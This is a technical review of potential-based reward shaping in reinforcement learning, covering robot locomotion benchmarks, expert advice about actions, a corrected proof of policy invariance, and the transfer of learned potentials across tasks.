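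In *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this distinction by combining a potential based on mechanical energy with a direct penalty for effort. Changing the weights in the potential does not change the optimal policy, but changing the weight of the penalty defines a new task with a different trade-off between performance and energy use. The weight of a potential can still affect learning, as it did for the soccer players, because it scales the agent's starting guess.

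Robustness to weights matters because testing a weight requires training a new policy. Trying five values for each of the benchmark's three terms would take 125 runs, or about 60 hours at half an hour each. Humanoid rewards usually have 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which uses a compact set to make tuning easier. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) compared their method with a 21-term reward for a four-legged robot, and had to retune the reward's weights for a different type of learning algorithm. Even three values for each of those 21 terms would give over ten billion combinations. If a wider range of weights works, an engineer can save several runs, which is worth more than finishing each run a few minutes sooner.

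Engineers often add a term directly to the reward because they want to change the task. When Xing and colleagues rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only for its speed, it learned to drag its torso along the ground. Their four-legged robot learned to vibrate its legs with a similarly simple reward. These policies earned about as much reward as proper gaits. Adding an exact potential would leave the bad and proper gaits about equal in return, so it could only influence which gait the robot found first. A direct term can make the bad gaits score lower than the proper ones.

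### Why learning was hardly faster

Jeon and colleagues did not test why the speed-up was so small. One likely reason is that the base reward was already dense. When the robot is commanded to move at 1 metre per second, it earns 1.4 per step for its velocity if it stands still, 6.1 at half speed, and 10 at full speed. It can therefore learn from small improvements long before it can run. Jeon and colleagues note that potentials are particularly helpful when the base reward is sparse, but they did not train the robot with a sparse reward.

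The benchmark's potentials also covered only part of the problem, because they described posture while most of the base reward depended on speed. PPO's critic has to learn V − Φ, the original value minus the potential, so it still had to learn how a movement would affect the robot's speed over the following strides.

Writing a better potential would be difficult. The value of a leg position depends on the robot's speed, the position of the other leg and the moment in the stride, and no one has a formula that combines all ten joints this way. An expert can say that an upright torso is usually good, but this gives little guidance on when to push off or where to place a foot. An earlier study by Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman did report that a simulated two-legged runner learned faster with potentials based on reference movements, but Jeon and colleagues point out that such results depend heavily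 on the quality of the references.

The short time step may also have weakened the signal. A robot that takes half a second to straighten up receives the increase in potential spread over 50 steps, whereas a direct reward term gives it the full value at every step once it is upright. Jeon and colleagues mention that the time step affects the scale of the potential-based rewards but leave this for future work.

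An experiment with a real robot arm offers some indirect evidence about the critic. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation and used the resulting value function as the potential on the real arm. This potential covers the whole task, including movements that no expert could write a formula for, but PBRS alone did worse than a version that also shortened the planning horizon to between one and four steps. With the shorter horizon, the arm reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at inserting a table leg within two hours.

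Shortening the horizon gives up policy invariance, but the arm no longer has to learn long-term values from scarce real data. The success of the shorter-horizon version fits the explanation that learning V − Φ is the slow part, but doesn't prove it, because that version, unlike the PBRS version, also learned a model of the arm's surroundings and used it for extra practice or planning.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

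Jeon and colleagues recommended the potential-based form wherever possible, but direct posture terms remain in use. *SSR* (2026) rewards a humanoid for an upright body (weight 0.5) and the right height (weight 0.4), using the same exponential form as the benchmark. *FORGE* (2026) also directly rewards upright posture and a target height.

The most relevant newer experiment produced a different result on learning speed. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. A large language model compared pairs of movements for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness, and a neural network learned scores from these comparisons. The robot's only reward was the increase in the weighted score from one step to the next, with no discount factor.

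As in the humanoid benchmark, this reward equals exact PBRS plus (1 − γ) times the score. It therefore has the same optimal policies as giving the robot the score directly, apart from effects at the end of an episode and changes in the score during training. Comparing the two forms mainly tests how well the robot learns. On all four terrains, robots that received the score directly learned much more slowly and ended up performing worse.

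This benefit is larger than in the humanoid benchmark, but it did not extend to every reward. Chen and colleagues also applied the difference form to a reward that a language model wrote as code and to one learned from a single overall judgment. In both cases, learning often stalled early or became unstable. They suspect that these rewards were too poor for shaping to help, but did not test this separately.

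The experiment also does not confirm the benchmark's result on weights. Chen and colleagues varied the weights only in the difference form. Several large weights for velocity and stability gave similar results, while high weights for smoothness led to low returns. Since there was no separate base reward, the weights defined the task itself, and policy invariance could not guard against badly chosen weights.

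Liao and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance on four continuous-control benchmarks with four learning algorithms. They used their potential and effort penalty together, so these results don't isolate the effect of the potential. No one appears to have repeated the humanoid weight sweep with both forms of shaping.

Some humanoid researchers use a related idea to define the behaviour a robot should learn, whereas potential-based shaping is meant to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) reward a robot for being close to a reference movement and penalize it if its distance from that movement doesn't shrink fast enough. The penalty has no matching bonus, so it doesn't cancel over an episode as a potential-based reward would. They prove that, under certain assumptions,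 an optimal policy for the core reward returns the system to its target at an exponential rate. *Chasing Stability* (2025) applies this kind of reward to humanoid running.

Potentials still serve their original purpose in robot manipulation, where the base reward is often given only for success. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds a potential to a reward of 0 or 1 for real robot arms, and *Rewarding DINO* (2026) does the same for eight simulated tasks, with a potential learned from images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also focuses on sparse rewards. *Rewarding DINO* warns that the guarantee doesn't apply because an image shows only part of the state, but the shaping terms still telescope when the potential is calculated from images.

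*Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) uses a potential to reward a robot for moving an object into a position where it can grasp it. According to the paper, rewarding the object's position directly can make learning slow. Its formula includes γ, unlike the one for the four-legged robot. In an endless task, exact PBRS without a base reward would give every policy the same return, so the robot's goal has to come from another reward term or from how episodes end.

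## Expert advice about actions, and an error in a proof

An engineer who rewards a robot for an upright torso is rating states. Many experts instead know which actions to take. Someone who has balanced a broomstick on one hand knows to push the way the stick leans, but could hardly say how promising a given combination of angle and speed is. For Cart Pole, this advice is easy to write as a reward, such as 0.1 for every push in the direction of the lean, but much harder to write as a potential. A method from 2015 seemed to convert any such advice into a potential automatically, but in 2020 its first author co-wrote a paper showing that the proof contained an error.

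### Why steady advice disappears

The obvious choice is a state-action potential of 1 for every advised action and 0 for every other. The shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) then depends on whether the agent follows the advice now and on the next step. With γ = 0.99, it is:

| Current action | Next action | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advised | Advised | −0.01 |
| Advised | Not advised | −1 |
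| Not advised | Advised | 0.99 |
| Not advised | Not advised | 0 |

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe a problem with expert advice about actions in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). Their expert wants to encourage the same action in two states but doesn't know whether the first leads to the second. If it does, the two potentials cancel. An agent that always follows the advice earns slightly less reward than an agent that always ignores it, and only switching between following and ignoring the advice produces a large reward.

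The advice still has some effect, because the agent adds Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action and so begins with a preference for the advised actions. But the expert wanted to reward these actions throughout training. Adding the advice directly to the base reward would do that, though the agent might then learn to collect the extra reward instead of completing the task, as the bicycle agent did when it rode in circles.

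### Learning a potential from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues looked for a potential whose shaping reward equals the expert's reward. If R_adv(s, a) is the reward that the expert wants to give, the potential has to satisfy

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_adv(s, a), or Φ(s, a) = −R_adv(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

The second form is the Bellman equation for a task whose reward is the negated advice. The agent can therefore learn Φ in the same way as its Q-values. It keeps a second table, with every entry starting at 0, and after each step makes the update

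Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[ −R_adv(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ],

where β is a learning rate and a′ is the action that the agent takes next. Because this potential changes during training, the shaping reward has the dynamic form, with the old potential for the pair the agent leaves and the new one for the pair it reaches. This method is known as dynamic potential-based advice.

Suppose the expert gives a reward of 1 for every advised action, γ is 0.9, and the agent now follows the advice almost all the time. The potential of an advised action settles at −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. An unadvised action followed by advised ones has a potential of 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 for an advised action and 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0 for an unadvised one, as the expert wanted.

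When chance affects the next state or action, the settled potential gives

F = R_adv(s, a) + γ( Φ(s′, a′) − E[Φ(s′, a′)] ).

The term in brackets measures how much better or worse the next pair is than expected. It averages to zero, so the shaping reward equals the advice in expectation, but only once Φ has converged for the agent's current policy. Since the policy changes as the Q-values change, Φ has to be learned faster than Q. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore reduced the learning rate for Q during training and kept β constant.

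### Two tests with good advice

In Harutyunyan and colleagues' first test, a SARSA agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. It received a reward only at the goal, and the advice gave a value of 1 to every move right or down. They trained agents in 50 runs of 100 episodes each, with γ = 0.99 and at most 10,000 steps per episode.

Agents that received the advice directly got worse as training went on because they learned that they could collect it forever. Stepping right and left forever collects about 50 in discounted advice, while walking directly to the goal collects a little over 30. Agents with the learned potential did not have this problem and learned significantly faster than unshaped ones. A fixed potential equal to the sum of the agent's coordinates did even better at the beginning, since the agent didn't have to learn it first. Harutyunyan and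 colleagues left this potential out of the comparison because it uses knowledge about states instead of actions.

The second test was a version of Cart Pole in which an episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps. The agent received a penalty for dropping the pole and 0.1 in advice for each push in the direction of the lean. Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor separately for each kind of shaping, and also ran all of them with γ = 0.8, the best value for the unshaped agent. These are the average episode lengths over the last tenth of training:

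| Shaping | Best γ | Steps at best γ | Steps at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice as a fixed potential | 0.99 | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential from the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 0.4 | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential came first in both columns. Advice added directly also did well here, because the task requires a cycle that keeps the pole in the air. The collapse of the fixed potential at γ = 0.8 fits the earlier arithmetic. Following the advice twice in a row earns 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.02, which is less than the 0 earned by ignoring it twice.

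The best discount factor for the learned potential, 0.4, is surprisingly low. At that value, a penalty ten steps away is discounted to about a ten-thousandth of its size, so the agent can hardly have been planning ahead to avoid a fall. It must have relied mainly on the advice, which is nearly sufficient for this task.

### The error

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that their method was policy-invariant as long as the second table started at 0. They added up the shaping rewards from the first step of training and were left with −Φ₀(s₀, a₀), the negative of the initial potential of the first state and action. They concluded that if every potential starts at 0, the agent has nothing to add back and can choose the action with the highest shaped Q-value.

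Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this is true only of the agent's very first decision. Harutyunyan was one of the authors. At a later time t, the agent compares the returns that it can still collect from then on. Write x₀ for the current state and action, x₁ for the next pair, and so on. The shaping rewards from time t onward add up to

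[γΦₜ₊₁(x₁) − Φₜ(x₀)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(x₂) − Φₜ₊₁(x₁)] + … = −Φₜ(x₀),

provided that the potentials stay bounded and are 0 at terminal states. For any policy, therefore,

Q(shaped) = Q − Φₜ(s, a).

The agent has to add back the potential it has learned by time t, which is no longer 0 and differs between actions. Devlin and Kudenko's dynamic potentials over states avoid this problem because they don't differ between actions.

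In the example with advice of 1 per step, shaping raises the value of an advised action by 10 and that of an unadvised one by 9, so the agent prefers an unadvised action only if it is better by more than 1 in the base task. In general, the settled −Φ(s, a) is the discounted total of the advice that the agent expects to collect after taking a. Adding the advice directly to the base reward would change the Q-values by the same amount. The method's two intended properties are therefore incompatible, because a shaping reward that equals arbitrary advice on average can change the optimal policy whenever the advice itself can.

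This makes it puzzling that the agents in the 2015 grid experiment didn't go in circles. One possible reason is that a loop earns much less than the advised reward while its potential is still falling. Suppose the agent keeps pushing against the right-hand wall, which counts as an advised move. With that experiment's settings (β = 0.1), the first push lowers the potential from 0 to −0.1, and the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−0.1) − 0, or about −0.1 instead of 1. The shaping reward stays negative for roughly the first 90 pushes, and by then the agent has probably tried something else. The training runs were also short, and neither test included bad advice.

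Bahrpeyma argues more generally that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates, a proof of invariance applies at best to an enlarged task whose states include those estimates, and does not carry over to the original task. The problem also concerns later work that builds on dynamic potential-based advice, including a method for transferring a finished policy to a harder task.

### Bad advice on four cells

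To test the derivation, Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.3 and a limit of 100 steps. A bad expert gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, stepping into the goal is worth 1. Stepping away and back forever earns advice worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, so an agent that counts the advice as reward should prefer never to finish.

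Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial share of random moves from 10% to 30% and 50%, in case the agents had stopped exploring too soon, but this did not help. Agents using the corrected rule, which chooses the action with the highest Q(shaped) + Φₜ, found the optimal policy.

When Behboudian and colleagues replaced the bad expert with one who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents unexpectedly learned more slowly than agents without any advice. We can see why from the first few updates. Suppose an agent with both tables at 0 takes an advised action that doesn't reach the goal. With β = 0.1, the potential of that action falls to −0.1. The shaping reward is still 0, because it uses the potential of the next pair, which hasn't changed yet. The agent therefore rates the advised action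 at 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and every untried action at 0, so it avoids the advised action.

Later, the shaped Q-value rises to offset the fall in Φ, but it always lags behind. Once both have settled, the correction removes the advice completely. A fixed state-action potential helps because it gives the agent a starting guess, whereas a potential that starts at 0 contains no advice at the beginning, when the agent needs it most.

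Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the original method's speed-up with good advice on the large grid and on a slightly different Cart Pole. But an expert had to choose between this faster learning and a method that preserved the optimal policy.

### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the base reward only. In a second table, it learns U(s, a), the discounted total of the advice it can expect, which corresponds to −Φ in the earlier method. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

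Q(s, a) + ξU(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The designer chooses C. If C = 100, the advice has half its original weight after 50 episodes and none after 100.

Here the first advised step raises U for that action above 0 while U for untried actions stays at 0, so the agent tends to repeat it, as intended. U also reflects future advice, so the agent may take an unadvised step to reach a state where it can follow the advice for longer.

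The guarantee follows from the usual convergence proof, because after C episodes the agent is an ordinary SARSA agent with an unusual Q-table. In practice, it is weaker than the guarantee for a fixed potential over states, where advice never has to be switched off. SARSA estimates the value of the agent's current behaviour, so while ξ is above 0, the Q-values are those of an agent that partly follows the expert. If the advice was bad, the agent needs enough remaining training to revise these values.

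These are the results compared with unshaped agents, along with the fading constant that worked best:

| Task | Advice | Best C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | Bad | 5 | Found the optimal policy |
| 2 × 2 grid | Good | 50 | Slightly faster |
| 20 × 20 grid | Good | 100 | Faster |
| Cart Pole | Good | 200 | Faster |

On the two larger tasks, PIES also did better than the corrected version of the 2015 method. The improvement on the small grid was slight because unshaped agents needed only a few episodes there.

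C is hard to choose. Behboudian and colleagues tried four values for each task and kept the one with the best learning curve. On the small grid they tried 5, 10, 20 and 50. The smallest worked best with the bad expert and the largest with the good one, so choosing well required knowing in advance whether to trust the expert. Someone with a new task would have to guess or use extra training runs to find out. They tested PIES with bad advice only on the 2 × 2 grid, where recovering from it takes very little time.

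### Letting the agent decide whom to follow

Two of the authors, Satsangi and Behboudian, later tried to remove the schedule. Their paper *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the agent decide before each episode whether to follow its own Q-values or the expert's table. This is a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The usual solutions assume the payoffs stay the same, but the agent's own policy starts out poor and improves, so a method that compares past returns can stay with a mediocre expert for too long.

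They proposed three rules. The simplest chooses at random between the expert and the agent, and permanently drops the expert once its average return falls below the agent's. The other two use a small neural network to predict future returns, on the assumption that returns never get worse with practice. One also chooses at random until it can rule out the expert with some confidence, and the other always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate of future returns.

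The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal. They tested good advice, hostile advice that pointed away from the goal, and well-meaning advice that led to a nearer exit worth only 5. With good advice, all three rules led to faster learning than no shaping. With hostile advice, the simplest rule stopped using the expert almost immediately, while the other two were slightly affected but recovered. With well-meaning advice, the standard bandit rule kept leading the agent to the small reward. The two predictive rules led it to the real goal, and the optimistic one did so almost as quickly as no shaping.

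The optimistic rule also sped up learning in Cart Pole and in the video game Pong, where the expert was a neural network that had already learned the task. Satsangi and Behboudian left the original fading schedule out of these comparisons, so the experiments don't show how much the choice between policies improves on a well-chosen C. The theory behind the predictive rules also assumes that following the expert doesn't affect the agent's own returns, but the advice speeds up learning because the agent learns from the episodes in which it follows the expert.

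### When the agent still needs the extra reward

Fading relies on the agent eventually managing without help. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with extremely rare rewards. They adapted PIES by replacing expert advice with a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and by fading the bonus within the reward instead of in the choice of actions. The bonus's weight reached 0 halfway through training.

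The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached 0 and never recovered. Agents that kept the full bonus throughout ended with higher scores, although with 20 runs each the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

Forbes and colleagues' own method keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would change which actions are best. The agent estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus. The method lowers the bonus if it makes an inferior action look as good as a better one, and raises it if it makes a good action look inferior. The agent's total bonus can then depend on its actions, which a potential over states does not allow. Agents with this correction scored significantly higher than those with the fading bonus. Agents with a version that introduced the correction gradually also scored higher than those with the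 uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038).

This repair could in principle apply to an expert's advice about actions, since it accepts any extra reward. But Forbes and colleagues tested it only with curiosity rewards, and their proof relies on accurate value estimates. An agent doesn't have these at the start of training, so the researchers phased the correction in.

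## A potential learned on a series of easier tasks

An agent that has solved similar tasks before may not need an expert, because the values it learned could serve as a potential in the next task. However, a table of values applies only to the states of one task. The value of row 3, column 4 in one maze is useless in a maze with different walls and a different goal. Konidaris and Barto (2006) therefore proposed in *Autonomous Shaping* that the agent learn to predict value from sensations that mean the same in every task. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) developed the method further in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*.

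### Two descriptions of a task

In an earlier technical report with the same main title, Konidaris and Barto (2005) give the example of a robot that must find a heat source in one building after another. It has a map of each building and a temperature gauge. Within one building, the robot's position on the map is enough to tell states apart, so it learns values for positions. This task-specific description is the problem-space. The positions mean nothing in the next building, but the gauge works the same way in all of them. Sensations that work the same way in every task make up the agent-space. They are usually too coarse to solve a task by themselves, since two places with the same temperature may lie on opposite sides of a wall.

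After solving a building, the robot uses the sensation and learned value from every state it visited to train a predictor L, which estimates value from sensations. Suppose the gauge read 15, 20 and 25 degrees at three places with values of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90, respectively. A straight line fitted to these points predicts a value of about 0.85 for a place in the next building where the gauge reads 22 degrees.

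Konidaris and colleagues mainly use L to supply the initial value estimate when the agent first comes across a state, and ordinary learning then corrects that estimate. By Wiewiora's equivalence, L could equally be the potential in a shaping reward. The 2005 report adds that L only affects the first estimate for each state, so it can't disturb values that the agent has already learned in its table. A neural network that estimates all values at once can disturb learned values, and may fail to converge.

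For values to transfer, the 2012 paper requires that the tasks share at least one feature and that their rewards depend on the environment in the same way. If the robot's next job is to find a cold store, the gauge still works but L leads the robot away from the goal. Without a description of the new job, the robot needs at least one full episode of it to find this out. The method is unnecessary if the shared features are enough to solve every task efficiently, because the agent can learn one policy for all of them.

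### Moving a rod to a target

Konidaris and Barto tested the idea on a square workspace containing a rod, some obstacles and a target. The agent has to touch the target with the rod's tip. In the 2012 version, it can slide the rod one unit forwards or backwards along its axis or rotate it by 10 degrees in either direction. Each action gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives a reward of 1000. The problem-space consists of the rod's two coordinates and its angle, so a 40 × 40 workspace has up to 57,600 states.

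The agent-space consisted of signals from five beacons. Each beacon's signal fell from 1 at the beacon to 0 at a distance of 60 units. A sensor at the rod's tip measured all five signals for each position it could move to next. L was a weighted sum of the signals and a constant, which gave six weights to learn. Including the squared signals raised this to eleven.

For each training task, the agent received a workspace of 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 units, drawn at random from a set of 100. It practised there for 100 or 150 episodes, updated L and cleared its value table. Konidaris and colleagues then tested it on a 40 × 40 workspace, where the shortest solution took 69 steps, without further updates to L. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

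In the first experiment, one beacon always stood on the target and the other four were placed at random. Agents without training needed over 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. After one training task, the average number of steps was at most just over 70,000, and after six it was between 20,000 and 40,000. In the second experiment, three beacons stood at the edges of the workspace, to the left of, above and to the right of the target. After one training task, the average was at most just over 25,000 steps.

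These are large improvements, but 20,000 steps is still almost 300 times the length of the shortest solution. The trained agents needed about as many episodes to settle on a good policy as agents whose tables started at 500, and slightly more than agents whose tables started at 0. Konidaris and colleagues suggest that once an agent has found the target, it has to unlearn overly optimistic predictions.

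With a single beacon on the target, training on the larger workspaces worked better. One possible reason is that L had to extrapolate to signals weaker than those in its training tasks. If the signal at distance d is 1 − (d/60)², it never falls below about 0.94 in a 10 × 10 workspace or 0.87 in a 15 × 15 one, but it can fall to 0.11 in the test workspace. With the triangle of beacons, which gave the agent more information, the size of the training tasks made no significant difference.

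### When the beacon is in the wrong place

To find out how much a bad feature would harm the agent, Konidaris and colleagues used a single beacon and moved it away from the target. They placed it at

b = (1 − η)g + ηr,

where g is the target's position, r is a random position and η is the amount of noise. With η = 0.5, the beacon stands halfway between the target and a random point. With η = 1, its position has nothing to do with the target.

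When the beacon was equally noisy in training and in the test, transfer reduced the time to the first solution for η up to about 0.6. When the beacon was noisy only in the test, transfer helped for η below 0.5. At η = 1, agents with transfer took up to nearly four times as long to find the target as agents without it, and more training made this worse.

A feature that stops being informative is therefore more harmful than one that never was. An agent that has followed a reliable beacon through 20 tasks has learned to rely on it. In 2005, Konidaris and Barto expected an agent with useless sensory patterns to do not much worse than an unshaped one. This is plausible if the sensors are useless from the start, since the agent has little to learn from them.

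The harm occurred mostly in the first episode. For every noise level below 1, the agents overtook those without transfer within the first few episodes. Policy invariance still holds with a bad L, but it doesn't help an agent that gets only one attempt at the task.

### Counting the time spent on training

The rod experiments did not count the steps that the agents spent on the easier tasks. Konidaris and colleagues did count them in Keepaway, the soccer exercise that Devlin also used. The keepers learned whether to hold the ball or pass it, and to whom. The agent-space was the list of distances and angles for a game of five keepers against four takers. For smaller games, the researchers set the distances and angles to absent keepers to 0 and those to absent takers to their maximum, so that the absent players hardly mattered.

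They trained keepers in games of three against two and measured how long they then needed to reach a fixed standard in games of five against four, which was to keep the ball for an average of 8.5 seconds. These are averages over 20 runs, in hours of simulated play:

| Episodes of 3 against 2 | Training time | Time to standard in 5 against 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
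| 1,000 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 14.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 |

A moderate amount of training saved more time than it took, but more than 1,000 episodes brought almost no further benefit. With four keepers against three takers as the target task (the one on which the agent uses its knowledge), training never reduced the total time. After 5,000 episodes, the time to reach the standard fell from 5.6 hours to 1.4, but those episodes had taken 14.8 hours. Training on easier tasks is therefore most useful when the agent can reuse the result several times, or when practice in the source task (the one on which it learned) uses fewer resources.

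Adding a second source task did not clearly help. Keepers that trained on 1,000 episodes of three against two and 500 of four against three needed 4.5 hours to reach the standard in the largest game. Keepers that trained only on the 1,000 episodes of three against two needed 4.0 hours. The runs varied enough that this difference could be due to chance.

### Choosing the features

The agents learned L themselves, but people made most of the decisions that allowed it to work. They placed a beacon on the target, chose which sensations to share, decided how to represent absent players and selected training tasks that resembled the test. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for finding an agent-space, and compare the problem to designing a state space. Their approach does save some work. For ten tasks, a designer writes ten sets of shared features instead of up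 to 45 mappings between pairs of tasks.

Snel and Whiteson (2014), in *Learning Potential Functions and their Representations for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, address the choice of features. They distinguish features useful for representing the solution to one task from features that capture what stays the same across many. In the heat-source example, the robot's map position is very informative in one building but useless on average over many. Temperature is less precise in any one building but informative in all of them.

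They measured this with k-relevance, the expected relevance of a set of features over a random sequence of k tasks. With k = 1, this is the relevance to a single task, and as k increases, it approaches the relevance to the whole family of tasks. They proved that, under certain assumptions, k-relevance converges monotonically to a limit. Their algorithm, FS-TEK, uses this property to estimate the limit from a limited number of tasks, and selects features based on the estimate. They showed its benefits on artificial tasks.

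The method still needs a list of candidate features and a representative sample of tasks. More recently, *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes states by the agent's predictions of what it will observe. These descriptions are also centred on the agent and independent of the task, but the paper uses them mainly to transfer skills.

### Which values should a shared potential approximate?

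The ideal potential for a single task is V*, but a family of tasks has no single V* because the same sensations can have different values in different tasks. Snel and Whiteson propose three targets for the shared potential and find that the best one depends strongly on the domain and the learning settings.

The most obvious target is the average of V* over all tasks, which has the smallest expected squared error, but it may not be the best choice. In a hypothetical example, an agent stands at a T-junction, and the goal is five steps away in either the left or the right arm, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the average value is 0.656 at the junction and 0.660 one step into either arm. A potential with these values gives the agent almost no guidance. A potential based on a policy of always turning left gives clear guidance, but it is wrong in half of the tasks.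 Which of the two leads to faster learning depends on how many steps the agent loses by searching the wrong arm.

In the second example, a 10-step route to the goal runs along a cliff, and a safe route takes 12 steps. With γ = 0.99, the start of the cliff route is worth 0.91 under the best policy, and the start of the safe route 0.90. But an agent that is still learning makes some random moves. If a tenth of its moves are random and one direction in four leads over the edge, it survives the cliff route only 78% of the time. This lowers the value of the cliff route to about 0.71, so a potential that reflects the random moves steers the agent to the safe route. V* is the better target for an agent that hardly explores, so the best target can depend on the exploration rate even when the tasks stay the same.

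### Learning a potential with a neural network

In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) replaced the handwritten features with a neural network. Meta-learning here means training on many tasks so that the network can adapt quickly to a new one. The tasks must share a state space, but their actions, transition probabilities and rewards can differ.

The network has two outputs, a value V(s) for the state and an advantage A(s, a) for each action. It combines them as

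Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′).

The maximum of the right-hand side over all actions is V(s). If Q has converged to Q*, V(s) is therefore V*(s), and the researchers use this output as the potential. In each round of training, the algorithm:

1. samples a batch of tasks and collects experience in each;
2. makes a copy of the network for each task and improves it with one step of Q-learning;
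3. adjusts the original network so that its Q-values move closer to those of the copies.

Zou and colleagues start by seeking the potential with the smallest average squared difference from each task's V*. If the network can't tell the tasks apart, that potential is again the average of their optimal values. To reduce this problem, they let the potential adapt while the agent learns the new task.

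Their first tests used Cart Pole with poles of different lengths. The network trained for 500 rounds of 10 tasks each and was then tested on 40 new poles. With the adapting potential, agents reached the maximum score of 200 after four updates. Agents that started from the same trained network but received no shaping needed eight. Even without adaptation, the potential helped new, untrained networks learn much faster than they did without shaping. It also helped agents that chose the strength of each push from a continuous range, although it had been learned on tasks with only two actions.

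In a second set of tests, the agents had to cross grids with random start and goal positions. The network trained on 800 maps without obstacles or 4,000 maps with them, and shaping again sped up learning on new maps. The potential was higher near the goal, so the network had learned a distance function similar to those experts write by hand.

The grid tasks were a favourable case for transfer. The network's input showed the agent, the goal and all obstacles, so by the criteria of Konidaris and colleagues, a single policy could in principle solve every map. In Cart Pole, the input did not include the pole's length, so one potential had to work for all lengths. In both domains, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The experiments therefore don't test transfer to a different kind of task, which caused the most harm in the rod experiment.

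Adapting the potential during learning also brings the difficulties of dynamic potentials, especially with neural networks that learn from stored experience. Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network and changing the potential less often than the value estimates, but presents these safeguards as ideas rather than established solutions.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies meta-learning to language models trained on rewards learned from human judgments. An additional training objective pushes the shaping function towards the potential-based form. By the end of training, the average deviation from that form was about 0.003, which the paper describes as negligible. The guarantee is therefore approximate, because small deviations can add up over an episode.

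### Potentials from a reversed task

*Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pairs of tasks in which one is almost the reverse of the other, such as opening and closing a door. A model learns a potential from successful runs of one task and then shapes the rewards of the other. The human contribution is to recognize that the two tasks are reversible.

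The paper compares four ways of assigning potentials to the states of a successful run. The simplest gives the state at step t of an n-step run a potential of t/n. Another uses γ^(n − t), which resembles V* when the reward comes at the end. The researchers chose t/n after comparing the results. One possible reason is that t/n gives the robot some encouragement to repeat a good run. Its shaping reward is positive for the first 99 steps when γ = 0.99, while γ^(n − t) gives a shaping reward of exactly zero at every step along the successful run.

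A potential that covers several tasks does not necessarily transfer to new ones. The image-based model in *Rewarding DINO* had already trained on all eight tasks for which it supplied the potential. Its results show that one network can store potentials for many tasks, but not how well it would guide a robot through a task it had not trained on.

### When transfer slows learning

*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines transfer as negative when the transferred knowledge delays or hinders learning. Values are especially prone to this because they depend on everything that happens later. Suppose a door is four steps from the goal in the source task. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the state at the door has a value of 0.73. In the target task, a wall behind the door lengthens the route to 21 steps, and the value falls to 0.12. The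 rewards and moves in front of the door are the same in both tasks, but a potential learned on the source task draws the agent to a door it should perhaps avoid.

*One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) explains that simple transfer of learning targets fails because of this dependence on later values. Its method reweights the source data so that the two tasks differ only by a one-step correction, which the agent can learn. The method changes the targets from which the agent learns its values, so it is an alternative to a transferred potential.

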